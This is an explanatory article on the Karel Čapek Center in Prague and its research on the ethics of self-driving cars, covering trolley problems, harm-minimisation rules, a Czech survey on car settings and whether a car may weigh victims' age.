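# The Karel Čapek Center on the ethics of self-driving cars and machine decisions

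## The centre and the question it took up

The Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology (CEVAST) is a group of philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists in Prague who study the ethics of new technology. Since 2018 its members have worked on self-driving cars, which software can drive without human control in at least some conditions. Such a car may get into a collision situation, where every possible manoeuvre causes or risks harm. For example, it may be unable to stop in time and have to either hit the pedestrian ahead or swerve into another vehicle. The software, rather than a human driver, then determines who or what bears the harm, which is called harm distribution.

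A human driver in that position has a second or less and mostly just reacts, while the manufacturer has years to decide what the car will do. That decision applies to every car that runs the same program, so it is something like a policy, and one can ask whether it is fair to the people those cars will hit.

### The trolley problem, and where it stops fitting

Philosophers already had a model, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in a paper on abortion. The driver of a runaway trolley is heading for five people and can steer onto another track, where there is only one. Hölzer (2025) retraces the argument that followed in *Enter Technico*. Foot compared the driver with a judge who could prevent deadly riots by executing an innocent person. In both cases one person would die instead of several, yet the driver's choice seems permissible and the judge's does not. One explanation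 is the doctrine of double effect, under which a harm can be permissible if it is merely foreseen, even when the same harm would be impermissible as a means. Foot thought this distinction explained little of the difference. She appealed instead to a stricter duty not to harm people and a weaker duty to help them. The judge would have to harm someone to help others. The driver will kill whichever way he steers, so he faces a conflict between two duties not to harm and may choose the smaller harm.

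In a 1985 version, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. On Foot's account, the bystander should not pull the switch, because pulling it kills one person, while doing nothing only fails to help five. Thomson judged that the bystander may pull it. But pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley seems wrong, even though that would also kill one person to save five. Thomson called this puzzling contrast "the trolley problem". Writers on self-driving cars mostly use the name more loosely, for the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it to kill one. In a 2008 article, Thomson gave up the judgment that the bystander may pull the switch, so even the supposedly easy case is not settled.

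Two families of moral theory treat these cases differently. Consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most well-being overall. Deontology is the family of views on which some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would have better results. A simple consequentialist would pull the switch and push the man. A deontologist who would pull the switch but not push the man must explain why the two acts differ.

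David Černý, the philosopher who has written most of the centre's work on cars, writes in the introduction *Autonomous Vehicles and Trolley Problems* (2022) that many scholars, perhaps most, have given up hope that philosophers' answers to the trolley problem would also apply to self-driving cars. The hope was that if the right choice at the switch is to save the most lives, a car could follow the same procedure. Scholars who hold the opposing view, which Černý calls "Trolley Pessimism", argue either that the two kinds of case have no relevant similarity or that the technical obstacles to making a car follow programmed ethical rules are insurmountable. Černý still finds the thought experiment useful. In the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Autonomous vehicles* (2022), he said that it shows what people expect of machines that distribute harm and helps in listing the situations in which a machine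 may damage property, health or life.

The bystander in the trolley problem knows that five people will die on one track and one on the other, whereas a car has only its sensors' estimate of who is there and how badly each would be hurt. There may also be no written rule, because the car's behaviour may come from machine learning, in which software derives its responses from examples. Behrends and Basl (2022), in *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that much trolley theorising rests on a mistaken assumption about the technology because it overlooks such details. Brian Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), thinks machine learning does not change the basic moral question, because the values that should guide direct programming, if it were possible, should also guide the learning as far as possible. That seems right about the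 values, but engineers would still need a way to check that a trained system has acquired them.

The American philosopher Patrick Lin argued in *Technology Ethics in Central Europe* (2019), a *Forbes* interview with two of the centre's founders, that ordinary driving already involves moral choices, such as how much room to give a cyclist or a child playing in the street. He was replying to the practical worry that trolley-like crashes may be too rare to matter. Giving one road user an extra half-metre may put another at slightly more risk, so a programmer can distribute risk even if nobody dies.

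### A shared platform in Prague

On 12 October 2018, three institutes of the Czech Academy of Sciences (State and Law, Philosophy, and Computer Science) and the Faculty of Science of Charles University signed the agreement that created the centre. According to CEVAST, the country had until then had no interdisciplinary centre for the values involved in science and technology. The founders wanted it to work on biomedicine, artificial intelligence and robotics, and to produce practical proposals as well as theory. They named it after the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who introduced the word "robot" in 1920.

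The centre is less of an organisation than its name suggests. Černý told Lin that it was "more of a shared platform than a self-standing institution". A December 2022 press release from the Czech Academy of Sciences, *Cestování budoucnosti od teorie k praxi* ("The travel of the future from theory to practice"), likewise describes a loose association of experts. The centre's members hold their posts elsewhere.

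Černý, the philosopher Tomáš Hříbek and the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann founded the centre. Černý studied in Bologna and Rome, took a doctorate at Charles University and works at the Institute of State and Law and the Institute of Computer Science. According to CEVAST's *David Černý*, his earlier books dealt with abortion, animal rights, stem cells, dying and the doctrine of double effect, so he already knew the concepts used in the trolley debate from medical ethics. Hříbek came from the philosophy of mind and, according to CETE-P's *Tomáš Hříbek*, heads the department of applied philosophy and ethics at the Institute of Philosophy. Daniel Novotný, of the theological faculty at the University of South Bohemia, has also worked on cars, as have Robin Kopecký and Michaela Jirout Košová, who took part in the group's surveys. Kopecký wrote the ethics part of *Souhrnná výzkumná zpráva umění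 a design jako řešení změn v dopravě*, from a separate project on design for autonomous transport at UMPRUM, Prague's academy of applied arts. The Ministry of Transport's *Final report Ethics Commission* lists Černý as chairman of the ministry's later commission on self-driving cars, with Hříbek, Novotný and Wiedermann among those taking part.

CEVAST's *The Research Program of the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science* lists what members worked on in the first two years, starting with self-driving cars. The topics under that heading are the choice of ethical principles for the cars, their effect on human autonomy, the safety of other road users and fair access to the technology. The rest of the list includes surveillance, machine consciousness, sex robots, popular beliefs about robot minds and the design of futuristic weapons.

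The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic, a state funder of applied research, gave the car project 4.5 million crowns under its ÉTA programme. The engineering newspaper Technický týdeník reported that the money went to the University of South Bohemia, the Institute of State and Law, the Institute of Philosophy and the Charles University faculty. Novotný said the team would build model collisions, turn them into visualisations for an online questionnaire, and study people's moral intuitions about driving software and their preferences as buyers. The promised result was an ethical analysis that manufacturers could use at once. Petr Konvalinka, the agency's chairman, said that nobody yet had such a solution and that highly automated cars could not go on the market without one. The second claim was too strong, since by October 2022 the Academy was reporting that some countries already allowed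 self-driving cars on the road, although the question of how to program them for accidents was still open.

Konvalinka also spoke of up to 90 per cent fewer accidents, and the Academy's 2022 press release attributes 80 to 90 per cent of accidents to human error. These figures deserve caution. Hölzer discusses a study that found driver-related factors, such as error, fatigue or distraction, in almost 90 per cent of crashes, but this does not mean that software would have prevented those crashes. Automated cars will also share the road with human drivers for decades. Even if there are fewer crashes overall, people outside the car could be in more danger.

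### The centre today

A second Technology Agency project, listed in the Institute of Philosophy's *Evaluating the behaviour of automated vehicles*, ran from 2023 to 2025 and examined whether such vehicles act ethically and lawfully on roads they share with human drivers. This time the Czech Technical University led, with Černý and the philosopher Juraj Hvorecký as co-investigators. The centre has meanwhile turned mostly to lectures and conferences on artificial intelligence. CEVAST's events page includes an online symposium with a Tokyo museum in 2021, a lecture by Lin in November 2023 and a conference in March 2024 on whether machines will rule the world. Its news page also lists a book launch in May 2025.

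A newer body, the Center for Environmental and Technology Ethics – Prague (CETE-P), has taken over much of CEVAST's institutional role. The Academy announced it in August 2022, in *International research centre focused on environmental and technology ethics*, as a unit of the Institute of Philosophy, and said that the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh would help to build it. Unlike CEVAST, it has a large Horizon Europe grant, which the Institute of Philosophy's *Establishing the Center for Environmental and Technology Ethics* dates from 2023 to 2027. CEVAST did not close, although the Academy's press release of December 2022 said that CETE-P would follow on from its work. Hříbek leads one of CETE-P's work packages, Coeckelbergh belongs to both centres, and the centres hold events together.

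The latest of these with a date is a public lecture by the philosopher Shannon Vallor on 16 September 2025. In the announcement, CEVAST's *The AI Mirror* (2025), the centre calls CETE-P its "sister institution" and presents the lecture as the first of an annual series. There is no clear trace of activity in 2026. It is safe to call the centre active until the autumn of 2025, but its status after that is uncertain. The centre is a platform without its own staff, so a quiet year does not necessarily mean that it has closed.

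### From the Prague conference to the Oxford volume

Work on the book for which the group is best known abroad began before the conference that led up to it. In 2018 the Institute of State and Law's *Call for contributors* asked for chapters on self-driving cars "beyond the trolley problem", mentioned interest from Oxford University Press, and invited future authors to a workshop in Prague to refine their drafts. Proposals went to Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University. According to the call, trolley cases still dominated the literature although manufacturers and engineers had rarely taken them seriously. It suggested asking instead whether navigation software sends traffic through poor neighbourhoods, whether human drivers will bully cars that they know will give way, and what happens to organ donation when fewer people die on the roads.

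The workshop took place on 27 and 28 June 2019 at Villa Lanna in Prague. The programme, CEVAST's *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, lists eleven speakers, including one from Audi and one from Renault, and an official of the Transport Ministry gave a welcome address. The workshop was meant to move beyond the trolley problem, but a good deal of it was about crashes. Giuseppe Contissa, a legal scholar from Bologna, presented the "ethical knob", a control that would let passengers choose, within legal limits, the moral setting their car follows in an unavoidable accident. This would move the decision from the manufacturer to the passengers, but pedestrians would have no say in either case.

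Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher from Liverpool, wanted to remove most of the choice. Cars cannot reliably tell a stranger's age by sight, and getting the information from a network would invade privacy. Davnall argued that without such details, the safest course is to brake in lane, because a swerving car may spin, surprises other drivers and needs more distance to stop. The proposal narrows the trolley problem considerably, but it leaves open what a car should do when there is good reason to expect that braking will kill someone and swerving will not.

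The sharpest theoretical disagreement was about whether cars need a single correct ethics. As Černý recounted it to Lin, Derek Leben defended contractualism (roughly, the view that the right rules are those people could agree on under fair conditions) as a universal standard. Saul Smilansky replied that some ways of programming a car are plainly wrong but several are reasonable, one giving more weight to safety and another to speed. Leben feared that this would end in nihilism, and Smilansky answered that ruling out the plainly wrong options is enough to avoid it. That answer works for a philosopher comparing theories, but a regulator who must approve one setting still has to choose among the reasonable ones.

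Oxford University Press published *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, edited by Jenkins, Černý and Hříbek, in September 2022. Only four of the eleven Prague speakers have chapters in it (Leben, Smilansky, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo and the philosopher Nicholas Evans), so it is far from a record of the conference. The subtitle had changed from "Beyond the Trolley Problem" to "The Trolley Problem and Beyond", and the contents match the new one. The first eight of the 26 chapters are on trolley problems, including Černý's on whether a victim's age may count and one by Novotný and the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom on cultural differences in driving. Another eight cover matters such as trust, abuse of the cars and business ethics. The last ten are on political philosophy and the city.

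Hříbek's own chapter closes the book. As he summarised the argument for the Academy, philosophers since Plato have attached political and human importance to the traditional city, which they understood as a city for people on foot. Cars destroyed, or at least disrupted, that city in the last century. One of the possibilities self-driving transport opens is restoring it to some extent. According to the Academy's press release, the new vehicles could be very light and take up less space, which would leave more for walkers. In the *Forbes* interview, Hříbek mentioned an idea under discussion in Amsterdam to admit only public-service self-driving vehicles to the city.

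That example also shows how much the argument depends on politics. The ban on private cars would clear the streets, and a city could impose one without automation, though cheap driverless shuttles might make it easier to accept. If residents bought self-driving cars instead, the streets would stay as full as before or get fuller. The call for contributors had included the question of whether individual ride-hailing would weaken enthusiasm for public transport. Hříbek claims only a possibility, which is reasonable, but events have not yet tested it. CAMP's *Autonomous vehicles*, an article from Prague's centre for architecture and planning, reports that the geographer Federico Cugurullo and the architect Nico Larco see no transformation of cities so far and blame costs more than technology. Larco thinks Prague should not alter its medieval street pattern for such cars.

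### How others received the work

The only scholarly review of the Oxford volume found so far is by Wane (2025), five pages in the journal *Prometheus*, published nearly three years after the book. Most of the praise comes from the institutions behind the book. CEVAST calls it the most extensive collection so far on the philosophical challenges of self-driving cars, and the Academy called it "the first ever complete monograph" on their ethics. It is a collection by many authors, though, and not the first. Hölzer cites it alongside a 2016 volume and recommends both to readers who want to look beyond crash scenarios, noting in the same footnote that the literature still concentrates on crashes. So three years after publication, the book was a standard reference for the wider questions but had not changed the field's main focus.

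Not everyone has accepted its starting point. According to the publisher's abstract, very few philosophers now think the trolley problem is a perfect analogy for driverless cars. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) treats the usefulness of the comparison as still in dispute. In *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo (2023) argues against the prevalent view that the trolley debate is largely irrelevant, and uses the bystander and footbridge cases to judge particular crash dilemmas. The two sides are closer than they seem, because an imperfect analogy can still be useful.

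The centre's best-known piece of publicity should be read with caution because it came from one of the centre's own members. In September 2019 *Forbes* ran Lin's interview under the headline "Technology Ethics in Central Europe: A New Hope in Prague", and Lin praised the centre for "immediately convening important meetings". CEVAST's policy paper, written before the June conference, names him as a member. He sat on the conference's scientific committee and gave its first talk, and the research group he directs in California was one of the organisers. Lin disclosed his membership in the interview's first question, where he thanked the founders for making him an external member. Pohl and Růžičková (2019), in *CEVAST is a new hope for technology ethics, says Forbes magazine*, told the Academy's readers that *Forbes* had "taken notice" of the centre, but did not mention that Lin was a member.

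## Minimising harm when a collision cannot be avoided

The centre's own proposal for collision situations is harm minimisation, the rule that the car should take the manoeuvre with the least expected total harm. The rule appears as an example in Centrum Karla Čapka's *Etická pravidla regulace AI* ("Ethical rules for the regulation of AI"), a policy paper from before the 2019 conference. The software would work in five steps:

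1. List the manoeuvres open to the car, such as turning left, turning right, carrying on, or braking hard in a straight line.
2. Predict the consequences of each.
3. Estimate the total harm those consequences would involve.
4. Select the manoeuvre with the least harm.
5. Carry it out.

Harm to everyone involved counts, so the car's own passengers get no special protection.

### Why cars are an exception

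Minimising harm is a consequentialist rule, yet in the same paper the centre rejects consequentialism as a basis for regulating AI in general. The centre does see an advantage in it, because a machine that only compares consequences never has to interpret conflicting general norms. By contrast, a medical robot with the norms "minimise the patient's suffering", "respect the patient's autonomous wishes" and "do not kill" would be unable to decide what to do if a patient whose pain nobody could relieve kept asking to die.

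A machine that is supposed to produce the most utility needs a definition of utility, and people do not agree on whether it means happiness, pleasure or getting what one prefers. Even if they did, the machine would still have to measure how much happiness an action had caused. The centre thinks cars largely avoid these difficulties because they have only a few options in a collision, and "utility" can simply mean keeping harm low. That is plausible, but people who agree that deaths and injuries are bad may still disagree about how many injuries are as bad as a death, so some of the measurement problem remains.

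For AI in general, the centre prefers a deontological system based on five principles: doing good, not causing harm, respecting autonomy, fairness and transparency. It gives the example of a robot that could save five dying patients by taking the organs of one healthy person. The robot must not do this, because killing an innocent person is murder, whatever the benefit. For cars, the centre expects a mixed system in which deontological requirements limit the weighing of consequences.

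It does not say what the limits are. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is heading for a crowded bus stop, and a self-driving car could stop it by pushing a smaller car into its path, killing the smaller car's driver. A car following only the five steps would do this, although it closely resembles pushing the man off the footbridge. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) propose supplementing harm minimisation with constraints drawn from the trolley literature, based either on the distinction between negative rights (not to be harmed) and positive rights (to be helped) or on differences in what people can claim. Such a constraint could protect the driver of the smaller car, who was not otherwise in danger.

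The policy paper also describes a second form of consequentialism, which judges general norms by what would happen if a whole society adopted them, and then judges single acts by those norms. The centre does not apply this form to cars, but it would suit them because a car's program works like a policy. A predictable rule, such as Davnall's rule of braking in lane, might do more good overall than a fresh calculation in each crash, even if it sometimes gave the worse result.

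### Comparing property, health and life

According to the policy paper, the algorithms must cover harm to property, health and life, and must be able to quantify and compare harms both within and across these categories. Černý (2022) develops this idea in *Etika minimalizace újmy* ("The ethics of harm minimisation"), using the trolley dilemma to define harm, separate the same three categories and classify the types of harm distribution. He pays particular attention to "inhomogeneous" distributions, where the options involve different categories of harm.

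In the simplest situation, the car has two possible manoeuvres, each of which harms only property, only health or only life. That gives six possible pairings, three of which compare harms of the same kind. Comparing repair costs can settle the property cases, and counting deaths can settle the life cases, at least if every life counts equally. Health cases are harder, because someone has to decide how a broken leg compares with the loss of an eye. Of the three mixed pairings, two involve property, and for these the ministry's commission later ranked life and health above material damage, which leaves health against life as the hardest pairing.

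Here is an illustration with invented numbers. If the car brakes, it will certainly injure two people seriously but kill nobody. If it swerves, there is a 5 per cent risk that it will kill one person, and otherwise nobody is hurt. The usual way to calculate expected harm is to multiply the severity of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If a death counts as ten serious injuries, then:

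- braking costs 2 × 1 = 2;
- swerving costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

The car therefore swerves, and would brake only if a death counted as more than 40 serious injuries. If life is instead given strict priority over health, no number of injuries can outweigh any additional risk of death, and the car brakes.

If preventing deaths has strict priority over preventing injuries, injuries will hardly ever influence what the car does, even though the rule sounds more respectful of life. Almost any manoeuvre at speed carries some small risk of killing someone, and under this rule the smallest difference in that risk always decides the matter. The car would accept two certain serious injuries to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a death. Human drivers do not follow such a rule, and neither do the authorities that set speed limits.

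Černý's general commitment to minimising harm is compatible with either method, because a strict ranking also determines which harm is greater. The policy paper seems to support swerving, because it calls for harm to be quantified across categories, which is most naturally done on a common scale. But it does not specify how much injuries should count relative to deaths, and the choice in this example depends on that weighting.

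### What the car can know

A car relying only on its sensors may lack the facts it needs to minimise harm. The Czech Ministry of Transport's *Annex 1 to the Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021) distinguishes between a vehicle that receives too little information and one that receives enough but evaluates it incorrectly.

The commission described two remedies. Operators can keep the cars out of complex situations by limiting their routes, speed or hours, as with a driverless bus that runs between university departments when other vehicles are not allowed on the campus. Manufacturers can also improve the car's perception with better sensors and with data from other vehicles and roadside equipment. Both remedies should reduce the number of collision situations, but they don't guarantee good information in those that remain, which will often arise because the car detected something too late.

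A better reply is that the rule only needs estimates good enough to rank the options correctly. In the example above, with a death counted as ten injuries, swerving remains the better choice unless the true risk of death is above 20 per cent, four times the software's estimate. When the options are closer together, a small error can reverse the ranking. So the objection does not defeat harm minimisation, but it does support braking in lane as the default when the difference between two estimates is smaller than their likely error.

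### Is the trolley the wrong model?

Besides involving uncertainty, driving differs from the trolley problem in who is at risk. The centre's survey team, Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues (2022), point out in *How virtue signalling makes us better* that the person at the switch is usually not at risk, whereas someone choosing a car may become its victim. Some critics go further and argue that ethicists should set aside rare, dramatic crashes and study how everyday driving distributes risk, as in Lin's example of how much room to give a cyclist.

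An engineering method usually called risk-based trajectory planning fits this approach. The software generates a set of possible paths many times a second. For each path, it estimates how likely a collision with each road user is and how badly the collision would hurt them. It multiplies the two, adds penalties for factors such as delay or discomfort, and follows the path with the lowest total. The planner uses the same calculation when overtaking a cyclist as when a collision is unavoidable.

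The calculation is the same as in the five-step rule, but it runs continuously and deals with much smaller risks. This considerably weakens the objection, because someone still has to choose the weights. It also exposes a weakness of the rule that is easy to miss in the trolley case. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a four-in-a-million risk of serious injury and puts nobody else at risk, while another gives each of five people in cars a one-in-a-million risk. The first path has the lower total, so a planner that only minimises the total will always put the risk on the cyclist. A programmer can prevent this by capping the risk to any one person or by giving extra weight to whoever is worst off. The five steps don't account for fairness, although it is one of the centre's five principles.

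Kopecký and Jirout Košová, both members of the centre, argue in *Obava ze ztráty vlastního aktérství a absence morálního aktéra* (2023), an essay on the fear of losing one's agency, that finding the best collision settings is not the most serious problem for public acceptance. They think drivers are more troubled by becoming passive passengers in a vehicle with no responsible person in control. They may be right about acceptance, though the evidence they cite is indirect, including a historical parallel with lifts, where passengers felt more comfortable if an attendant pressed the button. The ethical question would remain even if the public accepted a setting, because people can accept one that is wrong. A year earlier, writing with Černý and others, they argued that manufacturers must offer buyers sensible solutions to collisions, however rare these turn out to be, because many people distrust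 the technology.

### Should cars learn to drive like the locals?

Daniel Novotný and Soraj Hongladarom object to a single worldwide rulebook for self-driving cars. According to the Czech Academy of Sciences' summary of their chapter in the Oxford volume, cultures differ greatly in how people drive and deal with collision situations, so one set of explicit rules cannot work in both Thailand and the Czech Republic. They propose that self-driving cars should attend the driving schools of the culture where they will operate.

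Modelling a self-driving car's behaviour on that of human drivers makes good sense in ordinary traffic. Drivers in different places have different expectations about who gives way at a merge or how large a gap is polite, and a car that ignores them can be dangerous even if it obeys the law. The proposal is weaker for emergencies. In *Morální problémy autonomních vozidel*, Kopecký (2019) considers basing a car's collision behaviour on data from human drivers and strongly rejects the idea. Drivers' split-second reactions are inconsistent and probably do not match what the same people would choose after reflection, so copying them would waste the chance to settle the rules beforehand.

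The two views can be combined if the car learns local manners from local drivers and gets its emergency rules from public deliberation. The driving-school comparison is useful here because a school leaves out local habits such as speeding and tailgating. Somebody would have to choose what the car learns in the same way, using standards that do not come from the driving data.

The ministry's commission also wanted ethical recommendations to take account of local norms. Citing comparative research on European values, it said that Czechs care more about safety and clear rules than about the joy of innovation, and concluded that clear standards and an easily understood hierarchy of procedures would help to build trust. If that is correct, Czech culture is a reason for explicit rules, and a car that had learned its behaviour only from traffic would suit the country poorly. However, such national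 generalisations are too coarse to settle how a car should behave in a crash.

### What people say they want

The Czech Ministry of Transport's *Dotazník ke zprávě Etické komise*, a questionnaire that introduces the public to the commission's report, asks whether a car should hit one pedestrian to avoid hitting two. The commentary says that most authors favour minimising harm, but that a car that does so will sometimes have to sacrifice its passengers. According to the commentary, people approve of this in general but would refuse to entrust their own lives and those of their families to such a car.

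The Czech evidence is more complicated. Kopecky and colleagues put five questions to 2,769 volunteers in an online survey between May and December 2017. Respondents chose between three cars, which the questionnaire called the Tank, the Calculator and the Knight. The Tank, or "selfish" car, protects its passengers over any number of people outside. The Calculator, or "altruistic" car, minimises the number of deaths, even if its passengers die. The Knight, or "conservative" car, does not change direction if doing so would kill someone, even if staying on course kills more people. Respondents chose a car for themselves, first assuming that nobody could find out and then assuming that everyone could see the choice at a glance. They also chose one in secret for a beloved child. Finally, they imagined voting in parliament, once secretly and once publicly, on which type should be the only legal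 one.

| Choice | Selfish | Altruistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car, secret | 45.2% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Own car, public | 30.0% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| Child's car, secret | 66.6% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| Vote in parliament, secret | 20.6% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| Vote in parliament, public | 17.1% | 69.9% | 13.0% |

The paper reports a clear preference for the altruistic car, which holds for the votes and the public choice. But when respondents chose their own car in secret, 1,220 took the altruistic one and 1,219 the selfish one. The ministry's commentary is therefore too pessimistic about what people would choose for themselves, since nearly half would accept the altruistic car even in secret. It is more accurate about their families, because two thirds wanted the selfish car for their child.

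People were considerably less likely to choose the selfish car for themselves when others could see their choice. The share choosing it fell by about a third, from 45.2 to 30 per cent, whereas in the parliamentary vote it fell only from 20.6 to 17.1 per cent. Kopecky and colleagues used a statistical test designed for independent groups, although the same people had answered both questions. The figures for individuals are more informative and support the same conclusion, as 438 people chose the selfish car in secret and a different one in public, and only 32 did the reverse.

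The survey was anonymous, and respondents only imagined being seen. All five questions were on one page, which made the contrast between secret and public obvious and may have encouraged people to give different answers. The team suggest concern for reputation as a likely explanation but accept that their data cannot establish the motive.

The sample is also far from representative of Czech society. Participants came through a website and Facebook page for research volunteers and were not paid for completing the questionnaire, which took about 90 minutes. About 65 per cent were women, the middle half were aged between 25 and 32, and 38 per cent had a master's degree or doctorate. Just before the section on cars, they read that self-driving cars could prevent 95 per cent of fatal accidents and save roughly 600 lives a year in the country. The percentages may therefore be quite wrong for Czechs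 in general. The order of the answers, with people most selfish when choosing for their child and least selfish when choosing for society, is more believable, partly because earlier American research by Bonnefon and colleagues had found a similar gap between people's own safety and their family's.

Kopecky and colleagues recommend that the state decide which type of car is permissible. If buyers are free to choose, they want the law to require a visible sign of the car's type, such as a colour or stripes. They oppose taxing the selfish car more heavily, because the rich could then pay to avoid the sacrifice. Bracanović, in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, appeals to autonomy and justice to criticise the widespread belief that settings which favour saving more lives should be mandatory. The survey cannot settle that dispute, because a majority for the altruistic car would make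 a mandatory setting easier to introduce but would not show that it was fair to those who object. The questions also covered only deaths, not injuries, property or uncertain outcomes. The results therefore show some public support for harm minimisation in its simplest form, but not how injuries should be weighed against deaths.

### Innocence and numbers

The survey also left out fault, which another set of experiments suggests people care about a great deal. Kopecký and Jirout Košová worked on these experiments, reported in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023). Earlier studies had found that people expect robots, more than humans, to save the greater number. Those studies used trolley-like dilemmas, in which the alternative to saving more people is to do nothing. Sundvall and colleagues used a rescue dilemma, in which the rescuer must act either way and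 chooses only whom to save.

Eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, used a boating accident in which a human lifeguard or a robot could save either one innocent victim or two people whose carelessness had caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person than when it saved the two at fault. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. Participants also held robots to a stricter standard than human lifeguards, expecting them more strongly to save the innocent.

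This is a problem for a rule that only adds up harm. Suppose two pedestrians run into the road against a red light, and the car can avoid them only by hitting one person waiting on the pavement. If being hit would kill any of them, the five steps require the car to hit the person on the pavement. Many participants would presumably object, perhaps even more strongly than in the boating case, because the car would be killing an innocent person rather than failing to save one. This extrapolates from boats to roads, but the conflict is clear enough. A programmer could give less weight to harm suffered by people who broke the rules, and a car can often detect a red light. It would have much more trouble telling a reckless adult from a confused one, or from a child who did not know better.

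## Whether a car may take age into account

Černoch and Matušková (2018) opened *Etika pro budoucnost* ("Ethics for the future"), a magazine article for the Czech Academy of Sciences, with a case in which an elderly woman steps into the road without noticing an approaching self-driving car. A small child has slipped out of a parent's hand and is running towards her from the other side. If the car only brakes, it will hit both, but if it swerves left or right, it will hit just one. They expected most people to spare the child, who probably has more good life ahead and would therefore be harmed more by dying. Černý told them that cars programmed to spare the child would systematically discriminate by age. He thought two ethical considerations conflicted here and admitted that ethicists did not yet know what to do about it.

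Four years later, Černý (2022) responded to the charge of discrimination in *Autonomous Vehicles, the Badness of Death, and Discriminations*, his chapter in the Oxford volume. He argues that distinguishing between people by age is not necessarily discrimination.

### From discrimination to the badness of death

In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. An act is direct discrimination only if it fits a definition drawn from clear cases of it.
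2. Death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good life that person would otherwise have had. This is the deprivation account.
3. Younger people usually have more of that life ahead of them, so age is an indicator of how bad a death would be.
4. A car that uses age to choose between two fatal paths is therefore responding to a difference in harm.
5. Such a choice does not fit the definition, so it is not direct discrimination.

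Direct discrimination usually means treating someone worse than others because of a trait such as race, sex or age. Rejecting a job applicant for being black is a clear example. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. The chapter *Autonomous Vehicles, the Badness of Death, and Discrimination* (2022) offers a "semiformal" definition of direct discrimination only.

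If the definition required only worse treatment because of age, the argument would fail, because the older person is treated worse for that reason. Černý's conclusion needs a stricter definition, perhaps one that also requires the trait to be irrelevant to the decision, as race is to whether someone can do a job. The deprivation account then becomes important because it supplies the reason for thinking age is relevant to whom the car should hit. Černoch and Matušková wondered whether cars would one day use face recognition to compare people's friends, families or usefulness to society. The deprivation account counts only what the victim loses, so none of these would matter in themselves.

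### What the conclusion permits

*Autonomous Vehicles, the Badness of Death, and Discrimination* concludes that a car does not directly discriminate if it chooses by age between two trajectories that would each kill a human person. This conclusion does not cover cases where one path kills and the other injures, or where more people would die on one side. It also does not imply that the car must, or even may, spare the younger person, because an act can be wrong without being discriminatory. In Akademie věd ČR's *Autonomní vozidla* (2022), a Czech press release about the book, Černý says that distinguishing by age need not be discrimination under certain clearly defined conditions. The release does not list them, but one is evidently that someone will die on either path.

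If a car should minimise harm, and a younger person's death is a greater harm than an older person's, then the car should normally hit the older person. Someone who accepts both views but thinks the car should ignore age needs a separate reason, such as the unfairness of using age or the difficulty of judging how old someone is.

*Condotti verso un incidente morale*, a paper on the driverless car dilemma, proposes always sparing younger people. It calls this principle "time-relative equality" and defends it against the charge of ageism. The principle is egalitarian, presumably because the older person has already had more life. Černý's reason is different, and the two can lead to different choices when a young person has little time left.

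### A child of 10 and a person of 80

Suppose the child in the road is 10 and can expect roughly 70 more years, while the woman is 80 and can expect about 8. On the deprivation account, the child would lose nearly nine times as much by dying. The woman would lose more only if these estimates were badly wrong or the child's future were very bleak.

If the child has an incurable illness and will live only two more years, the woman loses more by dying, and a car that went by age would choose the greater harm. Yet a car that took the illness into account would give a sick child's life less weight, which most people would find worse than considering age. Moura's disability-rights brief, *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, examines bias in pedestrian detection and collision algorithms and calls for ethical frameworks that fully recognise disabled people's humanity. Under time-relative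 equality, the car would still spare the child, who has lived only ten years.

Among adults, age soon becomes a weak guide to how many years a person would lose by dying. An average 50-year-old might have 30 years left and an average 60-year-old 22. But if the 60-year-old is unusually healthy and can expect 27, while the 50-year-old has serious heart disease and can expect 15, the older person would lose more. Ordinary differences in health can easily exceed the 8-year gap between the averages. If age is to count at all, it makes more sense to use it only when the age gap is very large, such as between a child and an old person.

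Age also affects who survives. According to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), a 70-year-old driver is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same crash. If the younger driver has a 10 per cent risk of death and 60 years left to live, and the older has a 30 per cent risk and 15 years left, a car that minimises expected deaths will hit the younger driver (0.1 deaths against 0.3), while one that minimises expected years lost will hit the older (4.5 years against 6). So a rule that counts every life equally can still put people at a disadvantage because of their age, in this case the young. Minimising expected deaths would also make the car hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which penalises people for protecting themselves.

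People tend to spare the young when researchers ask them to choose. In the virtual driving experiment in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants had to hit one of two figures, drawn from a child, an adult and an old man, and they generally spared the younger. The researchers added kneeling adults to check that participants were not simply avoiding taller figures, and the preference for the young remained. Loss of future life may not fully explain this preference. *Ethical Implications of Social Internet of Vehicles Systems* (2018) reports that participants also chose to hit adults because they thought adults were more likely to survive.

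### Does a younger person lose more?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus would have rejected the deprivation account. He held that death cannot harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist. In the chapter, Černý defends the account against objections. A common defence is that people can be harmed without experiencing the harm. In 1970 the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the state of a contented infant. The patient is not unhappy, but losing the life he would have had seems a terrible misfortune.

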